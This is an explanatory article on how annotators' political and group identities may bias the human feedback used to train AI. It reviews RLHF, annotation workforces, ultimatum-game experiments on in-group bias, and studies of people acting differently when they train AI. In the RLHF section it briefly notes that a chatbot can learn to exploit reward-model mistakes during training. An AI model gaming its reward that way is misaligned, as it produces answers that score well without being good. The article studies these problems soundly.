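# How annotators' group identity shapes the feedback they give to AI systems

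## How do people's judgements train an AI, and where can group identity enter?

Developers train many AI systems on the judgements of people, called annotators. Annotators give feedback by labelling images and comments, rating or comparing chatbots' answers, or making choices that a computer records. A model then learns from this feedback. Annotators belong to parties, nations, religions and other groups, and so do the people whose words and conduct they judge. Researchers study whether these memberships change the feedback, and whether any change carries over to the trained model.

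Suppose an annotator reads that a man labelled "Republican" had $10 to share with a stranger and offered $3. The annotator marks the offer as acceptable or unacceptable, and a model learns from the mark. A second annotator reads the same record, except that the man is labelled "Democrat". If the two disagree, the offer cannot be the reason, since it is $3 both times. The reason might be the party label, the annotators' own parties, or whether the label matches the annotator's party. With only two annotators, it might also be a difference in temperament. The man is the target of the judgement, though a target can also be a text or an AI answer. The label is a group cue, meaning anything that reveals or suggests the target's group. Names and dialects can also be group cues, though they are less explicit.

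In the psychology study behind PsyPost's *Experiments show political affiliation trumps fair play in moral evaluations*, players knew only each other's party and past play, and they rated political opponents as less moral even after fair or kind treatment. The players were judging each other and no AI was involved, so applying the result to annotators is an inference.

### Labels, comparisons and recorded choices

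The simplest feedback is a label, which an annotator gives by putting one item in a category. Banerjee and Hamza (2026), in *The invisible labour behind 'intelligent' machines*, list typical tasks such as deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, whether a phrase constitutes harassment, or whether a facial expression signals anger or threat. From enough labels, a model learns to predict which category an annotator would choose for a new item. Whether an image contains a pedestrian is a matter of fact, but there may be no fact about whether a phrase is harassment apart from what people think, and then the model learns what these particular annotators thought. Banerjee and Hamza argue, without measuring it, that even these labels don't quite reflect the workers' own opinions, because annotators learn to draw the line between "normal" and "suspicious" where a distant client wants it.

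In a comparison, the annotator sees two or more AI answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers call the resulting records preference data. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a collection of people's feedback on many language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking the latest sources, since political positions change. The person preferred the second answer. A model trained on this record gets the request, the two answers and the choice, but not the reason for it. The record would look the same whether the person valued the accuracy, valued only the caution, or rejected an answer because it sounded like a political party they opposed. Comparisons are still popular because, as Liu and colleagues note, people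 often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. But the model learns only which answer the person preferred, not whether either answer is good.

With recorded choices, the person need not think of themselves as judging anything. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool had participants accept or reject offers of money, and the choices served as training data. Companies have begun to seek similar data from office work. In April 2026 Meta told its American staff that it would record their mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and screenshots, because its models needed examples of how people use computers. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) adds that accounts conflict on whether the recordings trained any model. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026) reports that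 Musk announced a similar use of SpaceX employees' contributions in August. A model trained on choices learns to predict or copy what people do, including what they do for reasons they would not defend aloud. Developers also cannot assume that people would have made the same choices anyway, since *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) found that people behave differently when they are training an AI.

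### From comparisons to a chatbot's behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the usual way to train a chatbot on people's comparisons of answers. It starts with a model that has learned to continue text from a very large body of writing. Developers usually first fine-tune this model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, in this case good answers that people wrote. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the rest of the process into four steps. First, annotators rank answers by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, if several annotators ranked the same answers, the developer combines their verdicts, for example by majority. Third, the developer uses the results to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers, with a formula that relates the gap between two answers' scores to the chance that people prefer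 one to the other. Fourth, the developer trains the chatbot further to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model matters most here, because it can score answers that no person has read. It replaces the annotators during the last step, so a habit in their judgements can affect far more answers than the ones they judged. The reward model also makes mistakes, which a chatbot can learn to exploit during training. Liu and colleagues explain that developers therefore penalise the chatbot for moving too far from the model they started with. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the chatbot directly on the comparisons without a reward model, but they still depend on the same annotators.

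Group identity can enter before anyone sees an answer. Coyne lists the decisions a developer has to make: whom to recruit, how to word the instructions, how to check the work and how to combine it. To check the work, a developer may compare annotators' judgements with "gold" answers that its own staff supplied, or with each other, and may drop annotators who give too many unexpected answers. If members of one group disagree with the majority more often, such a rule will remove more of them, although nobody intended it. Combining judgements can have a similar effect. When two annotators from one party accept an answer and one from the other party rejects it, majority rule records an acceptance and discards the disagreement.

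### Who supplies the feedback

Much of the paid work goes to contractors. Banerjee and Hamza cite industry estimates that about 70,000 people in India worked in data annotation in 2021, often on short contracts or through platforms that assign single tasks, and that much of the demand came from the United States. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) names Turing and Mercor among the newer annotation firms, alongside Scale AI, in which Meta had bought a stake.

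Other annotators work for the developer itself. xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes the chatbot Grok, calls its annotators "AI tutors". In September 2025 it laid off at least 500 of them from its largest team, according to a Business Insider report relayed in Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. The company had added about 700 people to that team since February, at advertised rates of $45 to $100 an hour, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025). Also that September, it promised ten times as many specialist tutors in fields such as medicine and finance. By June 2026 it was looking for Chinese tutors, as Liang (2026) reported in *xAI recruits Chinese AI tutors in push into China*. Each of these moves changes who judges the AI's answers, and a team of doctors and financiers probably differs in social background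 from a team of generalists.

Users also provide feedback. xAI's privacy policy allows the company to improve its service using the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give Grok's answers. No one recruits these users to be a representative sample. AI models now do some of the judging too. Liu and colleagues list "reinforcement learning from AI feedback", in which a model replaces the annotator, among the extensions of RLHF. People still influence these judgements, because they chose the criteria and wrote the text on which the judging model was trained.

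Outsiders can learn little about any of this. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure, mostly for the flagship models of spring 2025. Twelve of the points concern how a company acquires its data, and the average score on those was 31%. IBM scored 100%, Google 33%, Anthropic 25%, OpenAI 8% and xAI 0%. The twelve points also cover web crawling, licensed text and machine-made data, so these scores don't measure openness about annotators specifically. Three of the points do concern annotators: where new human-made data comes from, what instructions the workers receive, and the workers' pay, location and protections. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of the same project, gives xAI zero on each. Even a perfect score would reveal little about how annotators' group identity affects their feedback, because a company can earn the point about working conditions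 by stating that it does not know them, and none of the 100 points covers annotators' politics or social background.

The public knows about xAI's instructions only through press reports. Snoswell's *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* summarises a Business Insider investigation which found that xAI had told its tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". According to the onboarding documents, Grok should not impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, and should avoid claiming that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*, also crediting Business Insider, adds that reviewers had instructions to challenge Grok's answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics.

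Instructions like these could either keep tutors' own politics out of their feedback or leave room for it. Coyne describes one role for annotators as extension, in which they apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time for, and a good annotator answers as the designers would. If xAI's tutors did that faithfully, their feedback would reflect their employer's politics instead of their own. But someone still has to decide which debates have merit on both sides, and a Democratic tutor and a Republican tutor might disagree about that. We can't tell from the instructions alone which of the two happened.

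The political shifts that people have observed in Grok also should not be attributed to the tutors. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how the newspaper measured some of these shifts. Reporters reran 41 political questions under different system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) that xAI had used over time. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the mid-May 2025 prompt but gave an answer under the early July prompt, which told it to be "politically incorrect". These differences are evidence of the prompts' effect, but the test could not show how far, if at all, the tutors' feedback moved Grok.

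### The ultimatum game and its groups

To find out whether group identity changes a judgement, a researcher has to vary the groups while keeping the conduct being judged the same. This is hard with chatbot answers but easy in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum, say $10, with another. If the second player accepts, each gets the proposed share. If the second player rejects the offer, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept $1, because the alternative is zero. A person who rejects $3 gives up that money, and researchers read the rejection as a judgement of the offer, or of whoever made it. This reading has some independent support, as PsyPost mentions work by the psychologist Hanah Chapman and colleagues in which unfair offers elicited moral disgust. When an AI learns from the game, each acceptance or rejection is a recorded choice, the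 second player is the annotator and the proposer is the target.

A person's in-group is a group they belong to, and an out-group is one they do not. In studies of American politics, the in-group usually means supporters of one's own party and the out-group means supporters of the rival party. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) uses the terms this way for the dictator game, in which one player divides money and the other has no say. Its measure is the average gift to fellow partisans minus the average gift to rivals. The terms fit some annotators poorly, such as a contractor in India who labels posts by American partisans but belongs to neither party. That contractor may still judge one party's posts more harshly, but not because they belong to the other.

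Favouritism is also hard to isolate when the groups are political parties. A Democrat who rejects a Republican's offer may be favouring Democrats, or may hold beliefs about Republicans, fair or not, that make the same offer look worse. Psychologists avoid this problem by using minimal groups, which they create in the laboratory by a trivial criterion such as a colour or a taste in paintings. These groups have no shared history, policies or existing stereotypes, so any favouritism must come from membership itself or from what people expect of fellow members. Loustau, Glassman and colleagues (2024) ran two studies with 1,667 participants, assigning people to minimal groups in one and grouping them by their stated political positions in the other.

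### Three effects in one table

Suppose many Democrats and Republicans respond to the same offer, $3 out of $10, and each sees the proposer's party. The invented figures below show the share of responders who accept.

| Annotator (responder) | Offer from a Democrat | Offer from a Republican | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 75% | 55% | 65% |
| Republican | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| Average | 62.5% | 67.5% | 65% |

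The annotator effect is the difference in acceptance rates between annotator groups, regardless of who made the offer. Democrats and Republicans both accept 65% of the time on average, so the effect is 0 points.

The target effect is the difference in success rate that comes from the proposer's group, regardless of who responds. Offers from Democrats succeed 62.5% of the time and offers from Republicans 67.5%, so the target effect is 5 percentage points in favour of Republicans.

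In-group bias is the difference in acceptance rates between cases where the person judging and the target share a party and cases where they do not. The rates are 75% and 80% when they share a party, an average of 77.5%, and 55% and 50% when they do not, an average of 52.5%. The bias is therefore 25 points, by far the largest effect in the table. Democrats favour their own side by 20 points and Republicans by 30, because the target effect of 5 points towards Republicans is subtracted from the Democrats' bias and added to the Republicans'.

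A researcher who had the same data but recorded only the annotators' party would miss the bias. Only the last column would remain, with 65% for both groups, because averaging over the targets cancels each group's generosity to its own side against its severity to the other. The researcher would naturally conclude that party makes no difference. More annotators would not help, because they would only make the two 65% figures more precise.

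Recording the targets' party as well is not enough if the researcher looks at annotators' party and targets' party separately. Suppose that annotators of both parties accepted 62.5% of the offers from Democrats and 67.5% of those from Republicans. In-group bias would be zero, but the averages in the margins of the table would stay the same. To distinguish the two cases, the researcher has to compare the four inner cells, which give the acceptance rate for each combination of annotator's party and target's party.

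The averages also depend on the mix of annotators. The table gives both parties equal weight. If 80% of the annotators were Democrats, offers from Democrats would succeed 70% of the time and offers from Republicans 60%. The 5-point advantage for Republicans in the balanced table would become a 10-point advantage for Democrats, even though no annotator had changed their mind. A researcher who saw only the pooled figures might mistake this for a general dislike of Republicans. To find the in-group bias, the researcher would need to know the party of both the annotator and the proposer for each judgement. Ideally, they would also assign the proposers' party labels at random, so that chance determines whether the same $3 offer is labelled as coming from a Democrat or a Republican.

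## Do people judge the same conduct differently when the partner is from another group?

Psychologists and economists who study in-group bias usually find that people judge a partner from another group more harshly than one from their own for the same conduct. The difference ranges from barely detectable to very large, and some experiments have found that people are harsher on their own group.

### Groups with no history

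The social psychologist Henri Tajfel made minimal groups famous by showing how little it takes for people to favour their own side. The method dates from the 1960s. One of its earliest versions, which *Minimizing social bias with sequential collaboration* used again recently, groups people by whether they prefer a painting by Klee or one by Kandinsky. Other versions assign people to groups at random. In *Altruistic behavior in cohesive social groups*, participants chose between pictures and were then placed in a "Yellow" or a "Blue" group, supposedly because of their choices.

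Vyas, Diaz-Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *The ingroup bias in dictator- and ultimatum games*, divided people living in the euro area into two groups by their taste in paintings. For the ultimatum game, 774 of them stated in advance which splits of €10 they would accept from a member of their own group, from a member of the other group, and from someone whose group they didn't know. The lowest acceptable offer averaged €3.16 for the in-group and €3.31 for the out-group, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. Responders chose among whole-euro offers, so a gap of this size would arise if one in seven demanded a euro more from the out-group and the rest treated both groups alike. The average for the unknown partner was €3.30, almost the same as for the out-group, so these responders were favouring their own group rather than penalising the other.

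The bias may depend on how people can respond to bad treatment. *The impact of group membership on punishment versus partner rejection* (Loustau, Glassman and colleagues, 2024) compared two responses. In the first study, 659 Americans joined Team Cat or Team Owl according to the first three-letter word they spotted in a puzzle. Each was then paired with another player, who had to divide $1 between them by choosing one of two gambles. The selfish gamble gave that player a two-in-three chance of keeping the whole dollar and otherwise split it equally. The fair gamble reversed the odds, so a player who chose it could still leave the participant with nothing. Participants could then respond at no cost to themselves. Some could raise or lower the player's pay by up to 30 cents, while others could only decide whether to play again with the same player or with a new one.

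On average, participants who controlled the pay removed 1 cent from members of their own team and 3 cents from members of the other. The difference is statistically clear but tiny beside the effect of conduct, since an unequal outcome cost the player roughly 15 cents more than an equal one. Participants who could change partners showed no bias at all. They kept 53% of partners from their own team and 52% from the other. (The published table labels these figures as rejections, but it also gives 97% for partners who chose fairly and split equally, so they must be the shares that participants kept.)

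### Parties and causes

Real groups give people reasons to dislike each other. In a 2015 experiment, the political scientists Shanto Iyengar and Sean Westwood asked Americans to award a scholarship to one of two fictional school-leavers. Most Democrats and Republicans picked the one from their own party, even when the other had better grades.

Loustau and colleagues repeated their game with 600 Americans grouped by their position on abortion. Each participant met one player who shared their position, one who opposed it and one with no strong view. This time, participants who could punish chose between removing 30 cents from the player's pay and leaving it alone. They punished 29% of the time when the player shared their position, 33% when the player had no strong view and 42% when the player opposed it. The rates for dropping a partner were 44%, 45% and 47%, so the bias was again much weaker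 when people could only drop the partner.

Loustau and colleagues suggest that people punish to enforce a group's norms but choose partners with their own prospects in mind, for which the partner's intentions matter more. They acknowledge that the study's design could also explain the difference. A rejected partner's replacement always came from the same group, so participants who wanted to avoid abortion opponents had little reason to reject one.

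Participants in this study also treated opponents more harshly than allies when both had behaved fairly. They punished or dropped 4% of allies and 12% of opponents who had chosen the fair gamble and split the dollar equally. For selfish players who kept everything, the figures were 71% and 79%. The gap was 8 points in both cases. If participants had only been judging opponents' offences more severely, there should have been no gap when there was no offence.

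*Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA* (Fetchenhauer, Graczyk and colleagues, 2026) found much larger differences. It reports three experiments with 1,842 Democrats and Republicans in the weeks before the 2024 election, in which every tenth participant was paid according to one of their decisions. The first was a trust game. A sender could keep $2.50 or pass it on, and a receiver who got it could take $11 and leave the sender with nothing, or take $3.75 and give the sender the same. Among receivers, 33.5% took the $11 when the sender shared their party, compared with 53.5% when the sender was a political opponent.

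Greed could explain part of that, if people find it easier to take the $11 from an opponent. The second experiment, with 494 participants, removed the financial incentive. The receiver got $2.50 either way and decided only whether the sender would get $3.75 or nothing. Fetchenhauer and colleagues call this the nastiness game, because the receiver gains nothing by denying the sender the money. Only 8.1% left a member of their own party with nothing, compared with 34.0% for an opponent. In the third experiment, the rate towards opponents was 28.5%, or 21.9% among people who had first watched a video of political opposites getting along.

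Receivers treated senders of unknown party much like senders from their own party. Vyas and colleagues found the opposite with groups based on paintings, where people treated a partner of unknown group like a member of the out-group. Together, the experiments suggest that arbitrary groups make people slightly kinder to their own members, while American parties make people hostile to the other side.

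Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how far they *should* reward the sender. In the nastiness game the average was 6.42 for an ally, 6.31 for a stranger and 5.14 for an opponent. Among those who left an opponent with nothing, the average was 2.88, and the most common answer, given by 45.8%, was 1, meaning they should send nothing. Fetchenhauer and colleagues conclude that people who discriminated did so "with full conviction", which is too strong because fewer than half gave that answer. But many people did think their harshness was right, and an instruction to be fair might not change the behaviour of someone who thinks they already are.

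Good behaviour may not do much to improve how people judge an opponent either. *The Great Divide* (McGarry, Shteynberg and colleagues, 2024) reports the ultimatum-game experiments that PsyPost described, with 1,070 American undergraduates and 402 Americans online. In the undergraduates' version, described in *Politically Moral* (McGarry, 2022), each participant received a fair or an unfair offer from a member of their own party or the other. Neither fair nor kind offers narrowed the gap in moral ratings between allies and opponents. The gap was wider among strong partisans, but it also appeared among moderates, and on both the left and the right.

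This result concerns the gap between participants' ratings of allies and opponents. A fair offer could raise both ratings by the same amount and leave that gap unchanged, so the result doesn't show that participants ignored how opponents behaved. Participants also rated the person, whereas an annotator who has to rate the offer is answering a narrower question. Someone who thinks the other party's policies are cruel might rate its supporters lower and still agree that the offer was fair.

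### Who shows the bias

An average gap of 26 points could mean that everyone is somewhat biased, or that a minority is very biased and the rest are not. *Groupy and Non-Groupy Behavior* (Kranton, Pease and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment designed to distinguish these possibilities. In it, 141 people, mostly Duke University students, divided money between themselves and others, and between pairs of other people. Each participant first made 52 choices with no groups, then 78 with minimal groups that reflected their tastes in poems and pictures, and 78 with political groups, where independents joined the party they felt closer to. From these choices, the researchers could estimate how each person weighed their own income against someone else's, and whether the weights changed with the recipient's group.

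Among participants, 34% made the same choices whatever the partner's group. Another 20% gave up their own money to reduce what an out-group member received. The remaining 46% were closer to the average pattern, a milder preference for their own group. Many people showed bias only when the groups were political. With minimal groups alone, 62% showed no bias, 26% showed bias, and 13% fitted neither description. The share without bias fell to 40% when the political round was also counted.

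Kranton and colleagues call people who respond to group divisions "groupy". One piece of evidence that groupiness is a personal trait comes from comparing Democrats with independents who held the same political opinions. The Democrats were more biased, and the two also behaved differently when the groups were based on poems and paintings, where attachment to a party should not matter. The published version, *Deconstructing bias in social preferences reveals groupy and not-groupy behavior* (Kranton, Pease and colleagues, 2020), concludes that stronger party attachment did not drive the Democrats' greater favouritism. People who readily take sides may be more likely to join a party. The team also found that groupiness was unrelated to gender or ethnicity, according to *Desire to be in a group leads to harsher judgment of others* (Phillips, 2020).

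The percentages are rough because they come from one small sample around one university and depend on a statistical model that sorts people into types. The recipients also had not done anything for the participants to judge. Still, an average bias does not necessarily describe the typical person.

### When people are harsher on their own

Vyas and colleagues describe two opposing accounts of how people respond to a low offer from a member of their own group. According to the tolerance account, people are inclined to be kind to their own group, and accepting the offer also keeps the money in the group. According to the expectancy-violation account, people expect members of their own group to respect its norms, so they see a low offer from a member as a worse breach than the same offer from an outsider. Psychologists call this harsher judgment of group members the black sheep effect.

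Some studies find that people are more lenient toward unfair offers from their own group, while others find that they are harsher. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2022) review this conflicting evidence in *Effects of Ingroup Identification on Ingroup Favouritism during Fairness Norm Enforcement*. In 2013, Kubota and colleagues found that White Americans accepted more unfair offers from White proposers than from Black ones, especially if they scored high on a test of implicit racial bias. A year later, Mendoza, Lane and Amodio reported the opposite, also with real groups. Their responders punished unfair proposers from their own group more. Other experiments have found no bias in how people respond to offers. In *Endogenous Oxytocin Release Eliminates In-Group Bias in Monetary Transfers With Perspective-Taking*, 382 people gave more to their own group as proposers but showed no bias as responders.

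How strongly people identify with their group might explain the conflict. Mendoza and colleagues found that strong identifiers were the most severe towards their own group. Zhang and colleagues tried to create identification experimentally. They told 46 female students in China that they were typical or untypical members of a group of "specific" or "global" perceivers, supposedly based on a dot-counting task. The students then responded to offers that a computer presented as other people's. When the proposer kept 7 yuan out of 10, "typical" members accepted 91% of offers from their own group and 64% from the other. "Untypical" members showed no reliable difference. Strong identification therefore went with severity towards the in-group in one experiment and leniency in the other, and a 2018 study by Cram and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues review, found no connection. Identification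 does not seem to determine which group people favour, though it may strengthen whichever bias they already have.

The size of the offer matters in a more limited way. Nearly everyone accepts an equal split, whoever proposes it, so bias can hardly show up there. When the proposer kept 9 out of 10, the typical members accepted only 19% of offers from their own group and 3% from the other. Zhang and colleagues argue that group membership matters most for moderately unfair offers, because people can see them as either fair or unfair. That is plausible, but the sample was too small to reliably distinguish the 27-point gap for those offers from the 16-point gap when the proposer kept 9.

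The expectancy-violation account depends on what people expect, so measuring expectations should test it more sharply. In a second study, with 332 students and imaginary money, Zhang and colleagues asked how much people expected to receive. Those whose in-group partner was "very similar" to them expected 4.78 out of 10 from that partner and 3.86 from a dissimilar one. If disappointment led to punishment, they should have been harsher on the similar partner. Instead they gave a 46% chance of accepting a 7:3 split from the similar partner and 36% from the dissimilar one. Higher expectations went with more forgiveness, but they accounted for only about a fifth of the effect, and the researchers did not manipulate them. A better experiment would be to tell responders that their own group usually makes low offers. If the expectancy-violation account is right, this should make them more lenient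 towards their own group, since a low offer would no longer disappoint them. Zhang and colleagues' explanation, that good expectations encourage forgiveness, implies that it should make them less lenient.

The kind of group can't be the full explanation, since Kubota's team and Mendoza's both studied race. The kind of offence may matter more. Loustau and colleagues cite earlier work in which people punished members of their own group more harshly when the conduct deviated from the group's norms or when guilt was certain. A low offer from an anonymous stranger meets neither condition. It leaves room for excuses, and people may be readier to excuse members of their own group.

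Studies of bystanders give mixed results. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ingroup favoritism overrides fairness when resources are limited*, had 58 people accept or reject splits between two others. They accepted 36% when both were from their own group and 54% when both were from the other, a medium-sized effect (d = 0.50). Participants may have been holding their own group to a higher standard, or they may have been protecting the in-group member who received the split. In *The psychology of deterrence explains why group membership matters*, the researchers varied the players' groups and asked bystanders how they thought the offender would treat them personally. Bystanders punished selfish out-group members most, which contradicts the idea that people mainly police their own group, but they did not punish out-group members in general. The researchers conclude that people punish to deter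 those who might mistreat them.

On balance, leniency towards one's own group is the more common finding. Zhang and colleagues cite two literature reviews that reach the same conclusion, and the political experiments described here all point the same way. For non-political groups, it would be unwise to assume the direction of the effect without measuring it.

### From players to annotators

If a model is trained on people's choices in an ultimatum game where players can see each other's party, these experiments suggest that the data will show players rejecting the same offer more often when it comes from the other party than from their own. Rejecting an offer costs the proposer money, so it is more like punishing a player in Loustau and colleagues' game than like changing partners. If the groups were arbitrary, the difference might be too small to notice.

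The predicted bias also depends on who the players are. If a third of people ignore group divisions and a fifth will pay to hurt an out-group, two small teams of annotators with the same mix of political parties could produce quite different data. Balancing a team by gender or ethnicity would not fix this if, as Phillips reports, neither is related to groupiness.

Annotators who belong to neither side may treat the two sides more evenly. In *In-group favouritism and out-group discrimination in naturally occurring groups*, money was divided by supporters of two rival camps, the Reds and the Yellows, and by neutral people. The neutrals gave similar shares to the Reds (9%) and the Yellows (11%), but they gave more to other neutrals, so they still favoured their own group.

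These games are quite different from annotation. Most players were deciding about someone who had affected their own earnings, while an annotator usually judges what one stranger did or said to another. Having no personal stake may not make annotators more impartial, since Loustau and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which bystanders showed a stronger bias against out-groups than victims did. The games also made group membership unusually conspicuous. Players often knew only a partner's party or team, and many dealt with an ally and an opponent in quick succession. An annotator may read a whole conversation in which only a name or a turn of phrase suggests who wrote it. Annotators also have written instructions and an employer who checks their work, whereas nobody told the players in the nastiness game what a correct answer was.

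## Do people change their judgements when they know an AI will learn from them?

The players' choices in those games affected only their own and each other's pay, and no AI was learning from them. People who know that an AI is learning have another reason to reject a low offer, because doing so might teach the AI not to make such offers. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool of Washington University in St. Louis have been testing since 2023 whether this changes what people do, and have found that it does, at least in the ultimatum game. The same team's 2026 work on partisanship indicates that people also favour their own group while training an AI, though it is less clear whether training strengthens or weakens this favouritism.

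### Giving up money to teach an AI

In the first experiment, 213 people recruited online played 24 rounds of the ultimatum game, always as the responder. In each round, their partner offered them $1 to $6 out of $10. The researchers counted offers up to $3 as unfair and those from $4 as fair. An icon showed whether the partner was an AI or another person, with 12 rounds for each. Treiman and colleagues told 110 randomly chosen participants that their responses would train an AI and that they would face this AI in a follow-up session within a few weeks. In every round, these participants also saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the offer was training an AI. The other 103 played the same game but were not told about training.

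Participants who thought they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers than other participants, but accepted fair offers just as often. The difference for unfair offers was about a third of a standard deviation, calculated from the published test statistics. Whether the partner was a person or an AI made no clear difference.

Rejecting a low offer cost very little. At the end, participants received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was chosen and nothing otherwise. The bonus in the follow-up session was to be three times as high. Participants could therefore give up a few cents now so that the AI would offer more when more money was at stake.

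The second experiment, with 335 people, tested this explanation. One group again trained an AI that they expected to meet, another trained an AI that only other people would meet, and a control group did not train an AI. If participants were training the AI for their own later benefit, those who would never meet it should have played like the control group. Instead, they rejected unfair offers about as often as the people who were training an AI for themselves, and both groups differed from the control group by roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation. Personal gain therefore can't be the main reason. Treiman and colleagues mention a subtler kind of self-interest, in which people may train an AI well for others in the hope that others are doing the same for them. They suggest running the game without any follow-up session to rule this out.

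In this experiment, people training an AI also accepted fewer of the fair offers, apparently because more of them rejected $4. The first experiment did not show this effect, so it may not be stable. If it is, training an AI changes which offers people consider unfair as well as how consistently they reject them.

The researchers didn't tell participants how the AI would learn from their responses. Participants might have imagined an AI that copies people's sense of fairness, or one that looks for the lowest offer people will accept. Rejecting $3 makes sense in both cases, because even the second AI would learn that people won't accept $3. But the two beliefs could lead participants to behave differently in other situations. Treiman and colleagues expect people would become more punitive if they knew the AI was maximising its own earnings. Most annotators are in a similar position, since they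 may know that a model will learn from their work but not how it will learn.

### A change that outlasts the training

In 2024 Treiman and colleagues reported five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People again changed their responses to train the AI towards fair offers, whether or not they could benefit. The new finding was that people who had trained an AI in the first session kept to their stricter behaviour in a second session, even though the researchers told them that their responses in that session would not train one.

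Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit. But someone who refused $3 throughout the first session may simply have decided that $3 is unfair, and refused it again for that reason. Either way, an annotator who moves from one project to another may bring along the standards of the first, so a developer who wants to record people's ordinary preferences might do better to recruit people who have never trained an AI.

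### Why people become stricter

The researchers did not ask participants about their motives. The obvious explanation is that people want AI to be fair. In the account by Washington University in St. Louis, Kool suggested that the experiment may instead have brought out people's natural tendency to reject offers that seem unfair, and that they may have been "just taking the easy way out" without thinking about the AI's future. People may also have behaved better because they felt watched, since the reminder in the 2023 experiments was a picture of a camera, which the control group did not see.

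Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, changed the AI's role to test whether people train it by intuition or deliberation. Participants now trained an AI *responder*, which would answer proposals that they or other people made in a later session. Someone who expects to make offers to this AI benefits if it learns to accept low ones, because they can then offer it $2 and keep $8. Accepting low offers now teaches the AI to do the same and also earns more immediately, so the only reason to reject a bad offer is an immediate dislike of it. Across three experiments, participants rejected unfair offers, and the researchers infer that people who train AI rely more on intuition than on deliberation.

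The result counts against the idea that people calculate their earnings, but it doesn't show that they weren't thinking. Someone who had thought at length and wanted an AI that stands up to unfair offers would also have rejected them. A time limit would help to distinguish deliberation from a quick reaction. If people reject low offers because they have thought about what the AI should learn, the difference between training and not training should shrink when they have only two seconds to answer. If they are reacting quickly, the difference shouldn't shrink and might even grow.

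The control groups saw the same unfair offers and presumably had the same quick reaction to them, so that reaction alone does not explain the difference. Something about training the AI must have made people act on it more often.

Privacy rules increasingly require companies to disclose AI training and ask for consent. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In?*, therefore varied whether participants could opt into training and whether they could read about how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most people opted in, and most did not read the information. Those who opted in without reading played much like people who knew nothing of any training, while those who read it rejected unfair offers more often. In a second experiment, brief and detailed disclosures led to similar reading times and similar changes in behaviour.

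Participants who opted in knew that an AI would learn from them, but that knowledge alone did not change how they played, which does not fit well with the idea that people simply feel watched. The 2024 finding that people stayed strict after hearing that no AI was learning any more is also evidence against that idea. A wish to make AI fair explains the results better, because we would expect it to matter most to people who have understood what the AI will do and to whom. It also fits the 2025 result, provided we don't assume that such a wish requires much reasoning.

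This comparison is limited because participants chose whether to read the text. People who bother to read how their data will affect others may already care more about fairness, and they might have rejected more offers whatever the text said. The 2023 experiments avoid this problem because they randomly assigned the training instructions, and a reminder appeared in every round, but they had the webcam. Together, the results make it likely that information about training changes behaviour when people attend to it, but the size of the effect among ordinary readers remains uncertain.

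Paid annotators almost certainly know that they are training a model, since that is their job. A chatbot user who accepts a privacy policy without reading it and later clicks a thumbs-down is more like the participants who opted in without reading. The same person might therefore be stricter as an annotator than as a user, in which case a company that pools both kinds of feedback would be mixing two standards.

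### Does the partner's party matter during training?

When participants in the 2023 experiments had a human partner, they knew only that the partner was human and saw the outline of a head on the screen. The experiments therefore did not test whether a Democrat who is training an AI would reject $3 more readily from a Republican than from another Democrat. Treiman raised the general worry when the 2024 study came out, saying that her participants seemed to want a fair AI but "other people might have different agendas".

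The team has since tested this directly in a 2026 preprint, *Partisan by proxy*, whose subtitle states the result as "Ingroup favoritism biases how humans train and interact with AI". Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, cite the preprint as evidence that people's perceptions of an AI can shape how they treat it. This suggests that at least some of the partisanship was directed at the AI itself, not only at human partners. No other team appears to have published a comparable test.

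If the finding holds, people's group loyalties still affect their judgements when they train an AI. But for a developer, knowing that this bias exists is less useful than knowing how it compares with the bias people show when they aren't training one. We already know that Americans treat political opponents more harshly in games where nothing is learning from them. Training an AI could weaken that bias, strengthen it or have no effect, and we can't tell which from a subtitle. The invented figures below show the share of responders who accept $3 out of $10.

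| | Offer from own party | Offer from other party | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Training weakens the bias | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Training leaves it unchanged | 55% | 35% | 20 points |
| Training strengthens it | 60% | 30% | 30 points |

Average acceptance falls from 60% to 45% in all three training rows. A researcher who did not record party would see people becoming stricter for the sake of fairness, as in the published experiments, and could not tell the three cases apart.

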